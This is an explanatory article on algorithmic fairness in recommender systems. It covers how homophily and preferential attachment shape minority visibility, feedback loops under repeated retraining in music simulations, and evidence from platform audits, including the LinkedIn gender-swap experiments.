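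The researchers then calculated which accounts two recommenders would suggest in this network. On the same reading of Martineau's figures, women were 36% of the accounts with at least ten recommendations under Adamic–Adar and 30% under the two-step random walk. Among the most recommended 0.1%, women were 26% and 28%, respectively. Nobody received these suggestions, so the data don't measure how people would have responded.

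Women were the majority in this network, so by the theorem they should have gained. The Morning Paper attributes the reversal to men's stronger homophily, which remained after the researchers controlled for how much people posted. Instagram is thus an example of a homophilic minority gaining exposure, as in Fabbri and colleagues' simulations, though here the minority was men. Stoica (2023), in *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks*, likewise concludes that if the groups' homophily is unequal enough in the model, the order of the exponents reverses and the recommender amplifies the minority's advantage instead.

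### The condition on both groups

A short calculation shows when the minority gains. Let s_m and s_M be the minority's and the majority's shares of the network, and let h_m and h_M be their homophily as Fabbri and colleagues measure it. Suppose that everyone sends the same number of links. Minority members then send a fraction s_m + h_m of their links to their own group. Majority members send s_M + h_M to theirs, which leaves s_m − h_M for the minority. The minority's share of all links received is therefore

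s_m(s_m + h_m) + s_M(s_m − h_M) = s_m + s_m h_m − s_M h_M

The minority gets more than its proportional share only if s_m h_m is greater than s_M h_M.

Suppose a network has 100 people, ten of them from the minority, and each person sends ten links. If the minority's homophily is 0.4, its members send 50 of their 100 links to each other. If the majority is neutral, it sends 90 of its 900 links to the minority, which then receives 140 of the 1,000 links, or 14%. If the majority's homophily is instead 0.09, it sends 99% of its links to its own members. The minority then receives only nine links from the majority and 59 altogether, or about 6%. It has lost more than half of its incoming links without any change in its own members' behaviour.

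A majority homophily of 0.09 can outweigh a minority homophily of 0.4 when the majority makes up 90% of the network, because the majority sends nine times as many links. A majority of that size can't have a homophily higher than 0.1. Coleman's index makes the groups easier to compare by dividing each group's homophily by its maximum. In this example, the minority's index is 0.44, and the majority's goes from 0 to 0.9. The minority gains if its index is higher than the majority's, regardless of group size. Size still affects how much it can gain or lose. With homophily in both groups, a 10% minority can receive anywhere from 1% to 19% of the links.

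The formula gives the right direction for all four of Fabbri and colleagues' variants. It predicts that the minority will have 14% of links in G1, 67.5% in G2, 22.5% in G3 and 34% in G4. These are shares of links, not recommendations, but a recommender that suggests friends of friends works from existing links, so it is likely to start from a similar imbalance.

Fabbri and colleagues correctly conclude from G4 that the majority doesn't necessarily benefit when both groups are homophilic, but G4 is a favourable case for the minority. The majority's homophily was 0.2, out of a possible 0.3, and would have had to exceed about 0.26 for the minority to fall below its proportional share. In the other three variants, the majority had no homophily. The simulations therefore didn't test the situation in which the network model predicts that a minority loses.

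The formula also resolves the disagreement about heterophily. In the network model, heterophily helps a minority because the majority is heterophilic too. If everyone links only to the other group, a 20% minority receives 80% of the links. In G3, only the minority is heterophilic, so it sends links to the majority and gets no extra links in return.

For Instagram, the result depends on how the published ratios of in-group to out-group engagement (1.2 for men and 1.1 for women) were calculated. If they are adjusted for group sizes, the formula gives men 46.8% of all engagement, barely more than their 46% share of users. If they are simple ratios of likes and comments, women sent about 52% of their engagement to women, slightly less than women's 54% share of users. Men would then get about 51% of all engagement, which is closer to what the researchers observed. Differences in the photographs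 could also have contributed.

Researchers can easily miss the condition if they use a single number for a whole network's homophily. *Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025), a tutorial, lists at least 15 measures. The simplest is the fraction of links that stay within groups. In a network with a 10% minority, that fraction is 82% when nobody has a preference. In the example above, it is 86% when the minority gets 14% of the links and 94% when it gets 6%. The measure therefore rises whether the minority gets more or less than its 10% share. The tutorial's "class homophily", which compares each group's internal links with the number expected by chance, is closer to what the formula requires.

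### Why equal preferences hurt the smaller group

Both groups have the same h in the network model, but the minority is still at a disadvantage because h is a weight on each potential link, and equal weights don't produce equal homophily as the formula defines it.

At h = 0.8, once the minority's share of degree has settled, minority newcomers send 43.6% of their links to their own group and majority newcomers send 95.4% to theirs. The minority is 20% of the population, so h_m is 0.236 and h_M is 0.154. The formula gives 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.236 − 0.8 × 0.154, or 12.4%, which is exactly the share of new links that the minority receives in the network model. On Coleman's index, the majority scores 0.77 and the minority 0.30.

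The difference arises before popularity has any effect. A four-to-one preference for one's own group raises the majority's in-group links from 80% to 94%, most of the way to 100%, but raises the minority's from 20% to 50%, less than half of the way. People in a small group have few members of their own group to choose from, so even those with a strong preference will often choose someone outside it.

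To break even, the minority needs a stronger preference than the majority. Write a for h/(1 − h), the number of times as likely people are to choose their own group, which is 4 when h is 0.8. If the minority starts with its proportional share of links, it will keep that share when

s_m(a_m − 1) = s_M(a_M − 1)

The table shows the h that a minority needs for three levels of majority homophily.

| Minority's size | Majority's h = 0.6 | Majority's h = 0.7 | Majority's h = 0.8 |
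|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

To receive a proportional share of links, a 10% minority facing a majority with a homophily (h) of 0.8 would need to be 28 times as likely to choose its own members as equally well-connected outsiders. It would then have little contact with anyone else, so almost all of its links would come from its own members.

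In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment that connects the two sets of findings. They generated networks of 1,000 accounts with a 30% minority, using one-way links, preferential attachment and a separate h for each group. They then applied five link recommenders for 30 rounds. Each round gave every account one new link and removed a random link for each one added. Over the 30 rounds, the recommenders added about as many links as the network had at the start. They measured visibility as the minority's share of the top tenth of accounts by PageRank, an algorithm that ranks an account highly if other highly ranked accounts link to it.

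When both groups had an h of 0.8, three of the recommenders (Who to Follow, a personalised version of PageRank and a simple friends-of-friends rule) strengthened links to the majority and pushed the minority down the ranking. When the minority's h was 0.9 and the majority's was 0.7, the same recommenders increased links within the minority and raised its visibility. Both results agree with the last row of the table, since the minority's h was below the 0.89 it needed in the first case and well above the 0.80 it needed in the second.

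The minority's visibility also fell under these three recommenders when both groups were heterophilic. But the minority starts out over-represented in such networks, so at least part of this fall is the loss of that initial advantage. Across all combinations of homophily, four of the five recommenders reduced the minority's visibility more often than the majority's.

The exception was Node2Vec, which represents each account's position in the network as a vector and suggests accounts with similar vectors. It was also the only one that made links less concentrated. The fifth recommender suggested people who follow many of the same accounts, and it often raised or lowered the minority's visibility drastically. So the condition on homophily is a better guide to simple recommenders that follow links than to recommenders in general. Ferrara and colleagues didn't test their results on real networks.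 *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, reprints the study.

### Rankings of real and artificial networks

*Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* (preprint 2021, published 2022) tests the condition on a wider range of group sizes. It applies PageRank and Who to Follow once to artificial networks of 2,000 accounts, with minorities of 10% to 50%. Both algorithms tend to under-represent the minority when the majority is homophilic, represent it about proportionally when the majority is neutral and over-represent it when the majority is heterophilic. The main exception to the first pattern occurs when the minority is more homophilic than the majority.

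The study also estimates what best predicts the minority's representation under PageRank. The majority's homophily accounts for 61% of the predictive importance, the minority's homophily for 31% and group size for 8%. It makes sense that the majority's homophily matters most if most links come from the majority. A minority that is under-represented in the top 5% of the ranking usually remains so until the list includes about 80% of the network, so taking more names from the ranking rarely helps.

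The evidence from real networks is more mixed. The study compares its model with physics citations, retweets, links between political blogs and links between Wikipedia articles on American politicians. Preferential attachment and homophily together best explain the rankings of the blogs and the Wikipedia articles. For citations and retweets, preferential attachment alone fits better, even though Karimi and colleagues used the same strongly homophilic citation network to support their model. The study tests the fit to an overall pattern of inequality under PageRank, whereas Karimi and colleagues matched the minority's share of top ranks by degree. Even so, the disagreement is a reason for caution about how much homophily explains in any single network.

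The study suggests that members of a minority could overcome a homophilic majority by linking more to each other. *Stronger together?* reaches the opposite conclusion for groups below a quarter of the network, on the grounds that people who favour in-group ties also inherit their group's limitations. The formula supports the first view only if the majority's behaviour stays the same. If both people must agree to a link, or if majority members respond by linking less to the minority, h_M will rise along with h_m, and the minority may gain nothing.

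Small groups that gain from homophily may already be powerful. *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations* finds that inequality in citations depends largely on the difference between the two groups' homophily, which agrees with the formula. In one of its examples, the elite group is researchers at top-ranked institutions. When the study includes fewer institutions in this group, the group is both more homophilic and more dominant. The analysis also suggests that weakening preferential attachment would make a small, exclusive group less dominant when outsiders are also drawn to it.

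All these models treat homophily as a given preference. *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also arise without such a preference. In its model, people pass spare job opportunities to their contacts, and members of a privileged group have more to pass on. Each link takes both people some effort unless the platform recommends it, so privileged people may find it worthwhile to connect only with each other. This can widen the existing inequality, and the less privileged group doesn't have to be the smaller one. A high h_M on a professional network could therefore reflect the opportunities people can offer each other as much as a preference for their own group.

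### Clicks on content

A feed that ranks posts can give one group more exposure than another without anybody forming a new link. The formula still works if it counts the times posts are shown instead of links, because each viewer sees a limited number of posts. Then h_m and h_M describe the feeds the two groups see, rather than whom they choose to follow.

*Authenticity and exclusion* (Akpinar and Fazelpour, 2024) simulated such a feed for 1,000 researchers, 20% of them from a minority. The researchers posted about their work, which interested both groups equally, and about two other topics, each of which appealed mainly to one group. Nobody could follow or unfollow anyone during the simulation. In the main version, the probability that one researcher followed another was 0.5 within the minority, 0.4 within the majority and 0.1 between the groups.

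The ranker imitated Real Graph, part of the recommender that Twitter published in 2023. The ranker combined a viewer's interest in a post's topic with an estimate of how close the viewer was to the author, based on shared connections, similar interests and past reactions to the author's posts. A viewer who ignored a colleague's posts about a television series would therefore become less likely to see that colleague's research. So homophily in leisure interests could affect the visibility of professional posts, even though the groups were equally interested in them.

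The feed showed the minority's professional posts 72% as often as the majority's. The formula can separate the effect of the ranker from that of the follow network. On average, a minority member follows 100 people from the minority and 80 from the majority, while a majority member follows 320 from the majority and 20 from the minority. That makes h_m about 0.36 and h_M about 0.14. If the feed picked posts at random from followed accounts, the minority would get 15.8% of showings, and each minority member would get 75% as many as a majority member. So almost all of the gap comes from the follow network, and the ranker only lowers the ratio from 75% to 72%.

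The ranker affects who sees the minority's posts much more than it affects their total exposure, so a researcher who checked only total exposure would miss most of what it changed. If posts were picked at random, about 30% of the showings of minority members' professional posts would go to the majority. In the simulation, only 15% did, although 45% of those members' followers belonged to the majority. Being shown less often to the majority could matter a lot to the minority researchers, since many of the people who might cite or hire them belong to it.

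Similarly, minority members wrote 49% of the posts on the topic that mainly interested the minority, and received 46% of the showings of those posts. But they wrote only 5% of the posts on that topic that the feed showed to majority members, so the topic reached the majority mostly through majority authors.

Minority members whose interests were closer to the majority's reached more majority viewers with their professional posts. Akpinar and Fazelpour see this as an incentive to assimilate. But the correlations were weak, at 0.14 for interest in the majority's topic and −0.23 for interest in the minority's. Reach correlated much more strongly with the number of majority followers, at 0.72.

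The disadvantage grew over time only when the ranker used past reactions. A random feed and a feed that matched posts only by topic also put the minority at a disadvantage, but the gap stayed about the same. If no new links form, an early advantage can grow only through some other record of the past, which here was the record of who had reacted to whom. Akpinar and Fazelpour gave that record five times the weight of the other signals, partly so that changes would appear within 10,000 steps. The simulation therefore shows how the gap can grow, but not how quickly it would grow on a real platform.

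The feed also showed posts only from followed accounts. A ranker that can recommend strangers doesn't have to reproduce the homophily of the follow network, and can produce very different feeds from the same click rates. In the earlier example of an audience that is 80% majority, a pooled ranker gave minority creators no showings, while a fully personalised one gave them 20%. In the formula, personalisation makes s_m h_m and s_M h_M both 0.16, so neither group gains.

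Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how well the ranker has learned each group's tastes. Suppose minority viewers are 20% of the audience, and the ranker shows majority viewers only majority creators but fills 60% of minority viewers' feeds with minority creators. Minority creators then get 12% of showings, even though the two groups' preferences are equally strong.

The assumption that everyone sends the same number of links is also less plausible for feeds, since some people spend far more time on them than others. The formula can allow for this by weighting each group's homophily by its share of viewing instead of its share of creators. In the earlier example, a 10% minority received about 6% of links when h_m was 0.4 and h_M was 0.09. If its members did 30% of the viewing and both homophily values stayed the same, minority creators would get 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.09, or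 about 16% of showings.

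## Whether repeated retraining changes the share of exposure that minority creators receive

In Akpinar and Fazelpour's simulated feed, the minority's disadvantage grew over time only when the ranker used past reactions. Real platforms retrain their rankers on past reactions all the time, so minority creators might lose a little more exposure with each retraining. Most tests of this idea use music, because public databases list musicians' gender and nationality, which researchers can combine with the listening histories of thousands of people.

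### Three outcomes that can look the same

Suppose women get 25% of all plays on a music service, and a recommender trained on those plays gives them 20% of its recommendations. The recommender has amplified the imbalance, but we can't tell from this what will happen after it retrains. The table shows women's share of recommendations under three recommenders, assuming that listeners play exactly what they are recommended and that each recommender continually retrains on all plays so far.

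| Recommender | At first | After total plays double | After total plays grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the imbalance (matches women's share of plays) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Amplifies it once (always gives women 20%) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Amplifies it repeatedly (a fifth below women's share of plays) | 20% | 17.4% | 12.6% |

The last two are identical in the first round, so a study of a single round can't tell them apart. Listening histories can also mislead, because women's share of all plays so far falls even under the recommender that always gives them 20% of recommendations. It drops from 25% to 22.5% and then 20.5% as new plays gradually outweigh old ones. To show repeated amplification, a researcher has to retrain the model several times and find that the group's share of *recommendations* keeps falling by more than the chance variation between runs.

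### A single round

In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) used two datasets from Last.fm, a service that logs what its users listen to. After filtering, one had 112,291 users and 33,325 artists, and the other had 220,444 users and 12,900 artists. They looked up artists' gender in MusicBrainz, an open music encyclopedia, and kept only solo artists, about 23% of whom were women. Their recommender used alternating least squares (ALS), a common form of collaborative filtering that learns a vector for each listener and each artist.

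In the larger dataset, women had 25.3% of past listening and 25.4% of ALS's recommendations. But the first woman in a listener's recommendations came at position 6.8 on average, counting the top place as 0, while the first man came at 0.6. If women had been placed at random, only about three men would have come before the first woman. In the smaller dataset, the first woman came even lower, at 8.3. Since people pay most attention to the top of a list, women probably got less than a quarter of the exposure.

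Differences between listeners may explain much of this. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues, 2020) found in the same two sources that women made up less than a fifth of the artists in about 80% of listeners' histories. An average of 25% can therefore come from a few people who hear many women and a large number who hear hardly any and have to go far down their recommendations to find one.

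Shakespeare and colleagues also compared each group's share of recommendations with its share of past listening. They divided the difference by the original share, so a fall from 20% to 15% would score −0.25. In all four of their recommenders, women's share of recommendations was smaller than their share of past listening. A chart of the most popular artists reduced women's share the most, and two personalised forms of collaborative filtering reduced it the least.

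Popularity had the opposite effect in *Break the Loop*, where a chart of the most popular artists gave women 32% of recommendations in the larger dataset, more than ALS did. The results probably differ because Shakespeare and colleagues included bands, which they classified by the gender of most of their members, and *Break the Loop* did not. The five most-played male acts in Shakespeare's data were Radiohead, the Beatles, Pink Floyd, Daft Punk and Metallica, while the top five female acts were all solo artists, led by Lana Del Rey and Lady Gaga. Leaving out bands therefore removes many of the most popular men. How researchers treat bands can change whether popularity seems to help or hurt women, even if the recommender is the same.

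To see whether the recommenders favoured men as such, Shakespeare and colleagues repeated the test on listeners who had mostly played female artists (more than 60% of their history). There were only about 100 such listeners in one dataset and 400 in the other. For them, the recommenders gave female artists a larger share of recommendations than those artists had of past listening, so the recommenders seem to have amplified whichever preference was already dominant. The test covered one round, and the researchers note that it can't show long-term effects.

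### Retraining on what listeners accept

Ferraro and colleagues simulated long-term effects over 20 rounds. In each round, every listener played all ten recommended artists, and the researchers retrained ALS on the enlarged play counts. They ran the simulation with the original rankings and with rankings that moved every male artist down by a fixed number of places.

Without moving men down the rankings, there is little sign of repeated amplification. The chart of women's share over the 20 rounds runs only from 24% to 32%, so the share can't have fallen much below its starting level. Moving men down seven places raised women's share to almost two percentage points above their share of past listening, and moving them down 20 places raised it by more than six points. These changes reduced a standard measure of accuracy by 4.9% and 15%. Over time, the method had to move fewer artists because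 ALS had started to recommend more women by itself. Repeated retraining can therefore preserve a correction as well as a bias, at least if listeners play everything they are recommended.

Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It's Not You, It's Me*, tested how much depends on that assumption. They used Last.fm data from 2013 to 2020, with 78,021 listeners and 187,471 artists, 22% of them women. Besides listeners who played all ten artists, they simulated three other kinds:

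- Some played each artist with a probability of one half, or five per list on average.
- Others worked down the list, playing each artist with a probability of one half, and had a 30% chance of stopping after each one. They would play only about 1.6 artists per list and reach the tenth artist 4% of the time.
- The last kind did the same but were 10% more likely to play men.

The choice of listener made little difference to women's position or exposure over five rounds of retraining, while re-ranking had a much larger effect. Moving every man down seven places brought exposure closest to an equal split between men and women. Moving the first woman to the top of each list had a larger effect than a more elaborate method that aimed for 50% women but intervened only when their number was significantly too low. Without re-ranking, women's exposure was also concentrated on a smaller fraction of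 artists than men's.

Results from ALS barely changed between rounds. BPR, another form of collaborative filtering, learns to rank artists a listener has played above those they haven't. Its results went up and down without a clear trend, and Ferraro and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a response to the simulated listeners or noise from training.

The simulation tested only mild listener bias. If women made up 22% of recommendations, a 10% preference for men would lower women's share of plays only to about 20%. All four kinds of listener chose only from the recommendations, so the simulation couldn't show what happens when people find music elsewhere.

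### Local musicians over 100 rounds

The clearest evidence of repeated amplification concerns nationality. *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) examines how often recommenders suggest music from a listener's own country. Its Last.fm sample from 2018 and 2019 had 11,776 listeners and about 100,000 tracks, 40% of which were American. On average, music from their own country made up 18% of a listener's history.

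In each of 100 rounds, every listener accepted one new track from a list of ten. The top track was about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as the last. After each round, the model retrained on the enlarged data. By the end, accepted recommendations made up about a third of all the data. The table shows five personalised recommenders. Their local shares are calculated from the published percentage changes.

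| Recommender | Local share of recommendations after 100 rounds | Change from original listening | Direction over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuMF (a neural network that matches listeners and tracks) | 11% | −39.7% | Further from original listening |
| MultiVAE (a neural network that compresses and reconstructs histories) | 14% | −21.2% | Further from original listening |
| BPR | 17% | −6.6% | Possibly back towards it |
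| LightGCN (a graph neural network) | 17% | −3.5% (not significant) | Close from the start |
| ItemKNN (item-based collaborative filtering) | 18% | +0.4% (not significant) | Possibly back towards it |

NeuMF and MultiVAE showed repeated amplification, since local music's share of their recommendations kept falling as they were retrained. LightGCN roughly reproduced the original share. BPR and ItemKNN distorted the share in the first round, but the distortion then seemed to fade. None of the three recommenders in the earlier example behaves this way.

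All five models had the same starting data, simulated listeners and feedback loop, but the loss of local exposure ranged from zero to 40%, so the differences come from the models. This result is hard to reconcile with *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, which attributes exposure inequality to the structure of ranking and feedback rather than to the choice of model.

Poor predictions may explain some of NeuMF's result. NeuMF was the least accurate of the five models in the first round, so it may have relied mostly on overall popularity. A simple popularity chart reduced the local share by 47.5%, not much more than NeuMF did. Lesota and colleagues used default settings for every model, so better tuning might have helped. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because MultiVAE reduced the local share three times as much as BPR, even though the two were almost equally accurate.

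Behind these averages, results also varied widely between countries. After 100 rounds, Polish musicians' share of Polish listeners' histories was 28.5% higher under ItemKNN and 46.7% lower under NeuMF. Although ItemKNN preserved the average local share, it changed the mix of countries in listeners' histories more than any other personalised model.

These results cover musicians' exposure in their own country, which can differ from their total exposure. A Swedish singer could lose Swedish listeners and gain more abroad. American music also did not always replace the local music that lost exposure. Lesota and colleagues found more cases in which local music lost exposure than cases in which American music gained it, which suggests that some of the exposure went to musicians from other countries.

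### A minority in the audience

The effect of retraining on minority creators is often confused with its effect on minority *users*. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) reported in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* that the feedback loop had a stronger effect on the minority, but the minority in their study was women who rated films, and they didn't divide the films by their makers' gender.

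Mansoury and colleagues used a million film ratings by 6,040 people, 28% of whom were women, to simulate 20 rounds of retraining with BPR, user-based collaborative filtering and a popularity chart. Under all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose with each round, and the number of different films recommended fell. Women's recorded tastes also changed more than men's and moved towards those of the whole population, in which men supplied three quarters of the ratings. This could hurt creators whose audience is mostly women, because the recommender would represent that audience's tastes less accurately. Mansoury and colleagues stress that only the recorded tastes changed in the simulation, so the women might still have preferred the same films as before.

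They also offer a general argument for repeated amplification. Suppose the data contain D ratings, users add K new ones, and recommended films are more popular than those in the data by an average of θ. The average popularity of films in the data then rises by

Kθ / (D + K)

With 1,000 old ratings, 100 new ones and a θ of 11, the average popularity of the data rises by 1. Mansoury and colleagues conclude that the next recommendations will be more popular too, but this follows only if θ stays above D / (D + K) of its previous value, which is 10 in this example. If θ falls to 10, the data have moved closer to the recommendations, but the recommendations are no more popular than before, so the amplification happens only once. Mansoury and colleagues therefore assume part of what they set out to prove, although popularity did keep rising in their simulation.

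A minority's share of exposure doesn't have to fall even when popularity bias grows. Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) showed the steepest rise in popularity here, but local music seemed to recover under BPR in the simulation by Lesota and colleagues.

### Five feedback loops

These findings are hard to compare partly because a recommendation can affect several parts of a system. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five feedback loops by the part that changes. It illustrates each with a simulated recommender that decides whether to show one item to each of 1,000 users. The users belong to two groups, and in most of the simulations one group is much more interested in the item than the other.

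| Loop | What the recommendation changes | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the platform | The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | People's actual interests | The groups' interests moved to opposite extremes |
| Feature | The record of past behaviour used for predictions | An initial underestimate of one group's interest disappeared |
| Model | Which reactions enter the training data | Errors disappeared quickly for the more interested group and slowly for the other |
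| Outcome | How people react to an item, whatever their interest in it | Predictions became too high for one group and too low for the other |

Two of the five loops reduced errors. The feature loop did so because new behaviour gave the recommender accurate information about users whose interest it had underestimated. The model loop eventually corrected its errors because a few members of the less interested group still got the recommendation by chance. Without those chance recommendations, the recommender would have had no new data on that group, as with the newcomer who got no clicks in ten showings.

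Pagan and colleagues studied groups of users, but the same loops can affect creators. The sampling loop may be the most damaging, because musicians who can't find an audience may stop releasing music. The music simulations leave this loop out, since every artist stays in the catalogue for all the rounds. They also leave out the individual loop, so simulated listeners don't come to like local music less after hearing less of it. Both omissions may lead to underestimates of the harm to minority creators.

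A simulated listener who plays whatever is recommended is an extreme case of the outcome loop. The recommendation alone determines what the listener plays, and the recommender then learns from those plays as if they were evidence of taste.

### If people also choose for themselves

How much this assumption matters depends on what the recommender does in a single round. Suppose that women get 25% of the plays that people choose for themselves, and that the recommender always gives women a fifth less than their share of its training data. The table shows where women's share would settle after repeated retraining.

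| Share of plays that come from recommendations | Women's eventual share of all plays | Women's eventual share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.4% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| 100% | Falls towards 0% | Falls towards 0% |

If people choose half of their music independently, the loop lowers women's share by a limited amount. Most of the decline happens only when nearly everything people hear is recommended, as many simulations assume. If the recommender reproduces its training data, however, women's share stays at 25% in every row. ALS may come close to doing this, in which case it would hardly matter how many of its recommendations people accept. That could explain why the simulated listeners made so little difference in the 2024 study by Ferraro and colleagues.

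Two studies from 2026 vary the share of users' choices that come from recommendations, though neither divides creators into groups. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated music listening on Last.fm and shopping on Amazon, using several kinds of collaborative filtering and other recommenders. They set the probability that a user's next choice comes from the recommendations, and retrained the models at regular intervals.

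At any fixed level of reliance on recommendations, the variety of items that users consumed fell over time under every recommender. But at the end of the simulation, users who relied more on recommendations had often consumed a wider variety of items, so a researcher who looked only at the final results might conclude that recommendations broaden people's tastes. How recommendations affected the concentration of demand across all users depended on the model and on whether the data came from music or shopping.

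The recommender may not have caused all of the decline in variety. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options were popular items and another 40% were items they already consumed often. Choosing this way could reduce variety even without recommendations. The estimated effect of retraining therefore depends on the assumptions about what people would do without it.

In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) avoided some of these assumptions by using records of what people actually chose. They retrained language-model recommenders over five periods on data about films, books and local businesses. In one version, all new data came from recommendations. In the other, half came from users' actual choices in the same period.

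With recommendations alone, the recommended items generally became more popular over time. Adding real choices weakened this and other biases but didn't remove them, and had a larger effect on accuracy. In a system where a language model chose the films, the share of relevant films it found fell by up to 6.2% over the five periods with recommendations alone, but rose by 23.7% with the mixed data. The mixed data also made the model less influenced by its own earlier suggestions. The item it gave most attention to in a user's history was one of these suggestions for 86–92% of users with recommendations alone, compared with 45–65% with the mixed data.

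### Newer recommenders

The music simulations mostly use older forms of collaborative filtering, whereas X and LinkedIn now rank their feeds with transformers. Researchers have started to run newer models through the same loop. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two generative recommenders with two conventional models that predict a user's next purchase. A generative recommender represents each item as a short sequence of codes and generates the codes for its next suggestion one at a time, much as a language model generates words.

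The users were also language models, each with a profile based on a real Amazon customer's purchases. There were 5,000 for office products and 20,000 for toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, every simulated user picked one item from a list, and the recommender retrained on the results. The generative recommenders generally kept each user's recommendations more varied, and different users' recommendations became alike more slowly. Even so, the range of codes they produced could narrow over the rounds. Larger models kept a wider range and were less likely to lose niche items.

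These results are encouraging for small creators, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure any group's share of exposure, which can fall even as variety rises. The simulated users also had to choose something from every list, so they couldn't ignore the recommendations and look elsewhere.

Language models can also introduce group bias by mislabelling users' gender. In Park and colleagues' film data, a language model that wrote profiles from viewing histories labelled about 86% of users as men, more than the true proportion. The figure rose by almost one percentage point over the five periods. A recommender that relied on such profiles would treat many women as men, so creators whose work appeals mainly to women could lose viewers.

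The way a generative recommender assigns codes to items may also matter for minority creators. Yang and colleagues found that recommendations narrowed more when the codes were based on users' past behaviour than when they were based on item descriptions. Like LinkedIn's text-based search, description-based codes do not need past user behaviour, so they also work for new songs that nobody has played.

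## What platform data show about visibility gaps and their causes

In a simulation, researchers can retrain the same recommender a hundred times, and they know which group every artist belongs to. A real platform has only one history, and outside researchers see little of it. They can often find a visibility gap, but they have to rule out other explanations to show that a learned ranker causes it. Showing that a feedback loop widens the gap requires tracking it as the ranker is retrained.

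A visibility gap alone is weak evidence about its cause. In 2016, Shirin Nilizadeh and colleagues studied about 94,000 Twitter users. Among less visible users, those perceived as women were somewhat more visible than men, but among the most visible users, men had a strong advantage. This resembles the glass ceiling in Avin and colleagues' theorem, but Twitter's main feed was mostly chronological at the time, so a learned feed ranker can't have caused much of the gap.

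Freelance marketplaces have a similar problem. In a 2017 study of 13,500 worker profiles from TaskRabbit and Fiverr, Anikó Hannák and colleagues found that customers' reviews and ratings were correlated with workers' gender and race. On TaskRabbit, gender and race were also correlated with position in the search results, although the disadvantaged group differed between cities. If the search engine ranks workers with good reviews higher, customers' bias could produce such a gap even if the engine ranks workers with the same reviews equally.

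### Separating the ranker from everything else

A visibility gap can have causes other than the ranker. People may click more on men's posts even when they see equal numbers of posts by men and women. One group may post less often, or about subjects that interest fewer people. The platform's moderators and automated filters may also remove or hide one group's posts more often.

The best way to isolate the ranker's effect is to give a random sample of users a feed without it, as Twitter did when it introduced ranking. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) write in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* that researchers who compared the two feeds found that ranking amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries, but found no significant association between individual politicians' parties and how much it amplified them. Even a randomised experiment inside the platform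 can therefore give different results depending on whether researchers compare whole groups or their individual members.

Researchers outside the platform can't assign users to different feeds, so they have to compare posts or accounts that already differ, or create artificial accounts and record what the platform recommends to them.

### The LinkedIn experiments

In November 2025, women on LinkedIn started changing the gender on their profiles to male to see whether more people would see their posts. Rosseinsky, in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*, traces the trend to a test by the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, who asked two men to publish the same posts as them at the same time. The women together had more than 154,000 followers and the men had about 9,400, but the men's posts did much better. According to Telford, in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading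 as men*, Gallop's post reached about 800 people, less than 1% of her followers, while both men got several thousand impressions.

Dozens of women then tried changing their own profiles. *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) and *What women 'bro-coding' their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe's tech industry* (Sifted, 2025) give further results.

| User | What she changed | Period | Reported result | Source |
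|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender, profile text and the wording of old posts | A week | Views up 399% | Rosseinsky |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name | A day, compared with the previous week | Impressions up 818% | Hinchliffe |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | A week | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
| Chelsea Ranger | Gender setting only | Two weeks | Impressions up 914% | Sifted |
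| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | About three months | Impressions more than doubled | Rosseinsky |
| Cass Cooper, who is Black | Profile changed to a white man's, and to a Black man's | As little as a day | Reach fell both times, further as a Black man | Telford |

Some of the rises had effects outside LinkedIn, so they weren't just errors in its statistics. During Taylor's week as a man, her newsletter had 161% more visitors than the week before, according to an AFP report in Mathrubhumi. But Telford reviewed hundreds of posts and comments about the experiments and found both women and men whose visibility hardly changed. Sifted reports that some men who switched to female lost engagement, while others saw little or no difference.

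Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, denied that its systems use age, race or gender to determine the visibility of posts. Social Media Today quotes her as saying that LinkedIn's staff had tested a number of the posts in question and found that gender and pronouns did not influence their distribution.

### What a before-and-after test can show

The women's changes test different things. Readers can see a new name and photograph and may react differently to a man, so any rise in visibility could come from the audience. Rewriting posts changes the ranker's input as well as what people read. Changing only the gender setting comes closest to testing LinkedIn's denial, because readers probably won't notice it. If the setting caused the results of Taylor, Ranger and Ayling, the denial would be wrong.

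However, a user's reach varies a lot from week to week. Suppose that in half of all weeks it is more than double or less than half its usual level, and that these swings follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If 1,000 women with such accounts changed the setting and LinkedIn ignored it, about 170 would still see their reach at least quadruple from one week to the next, and about 60 would see it rise by at least 818%. Equally large falls would be just as common, but people are less likely to post about them.

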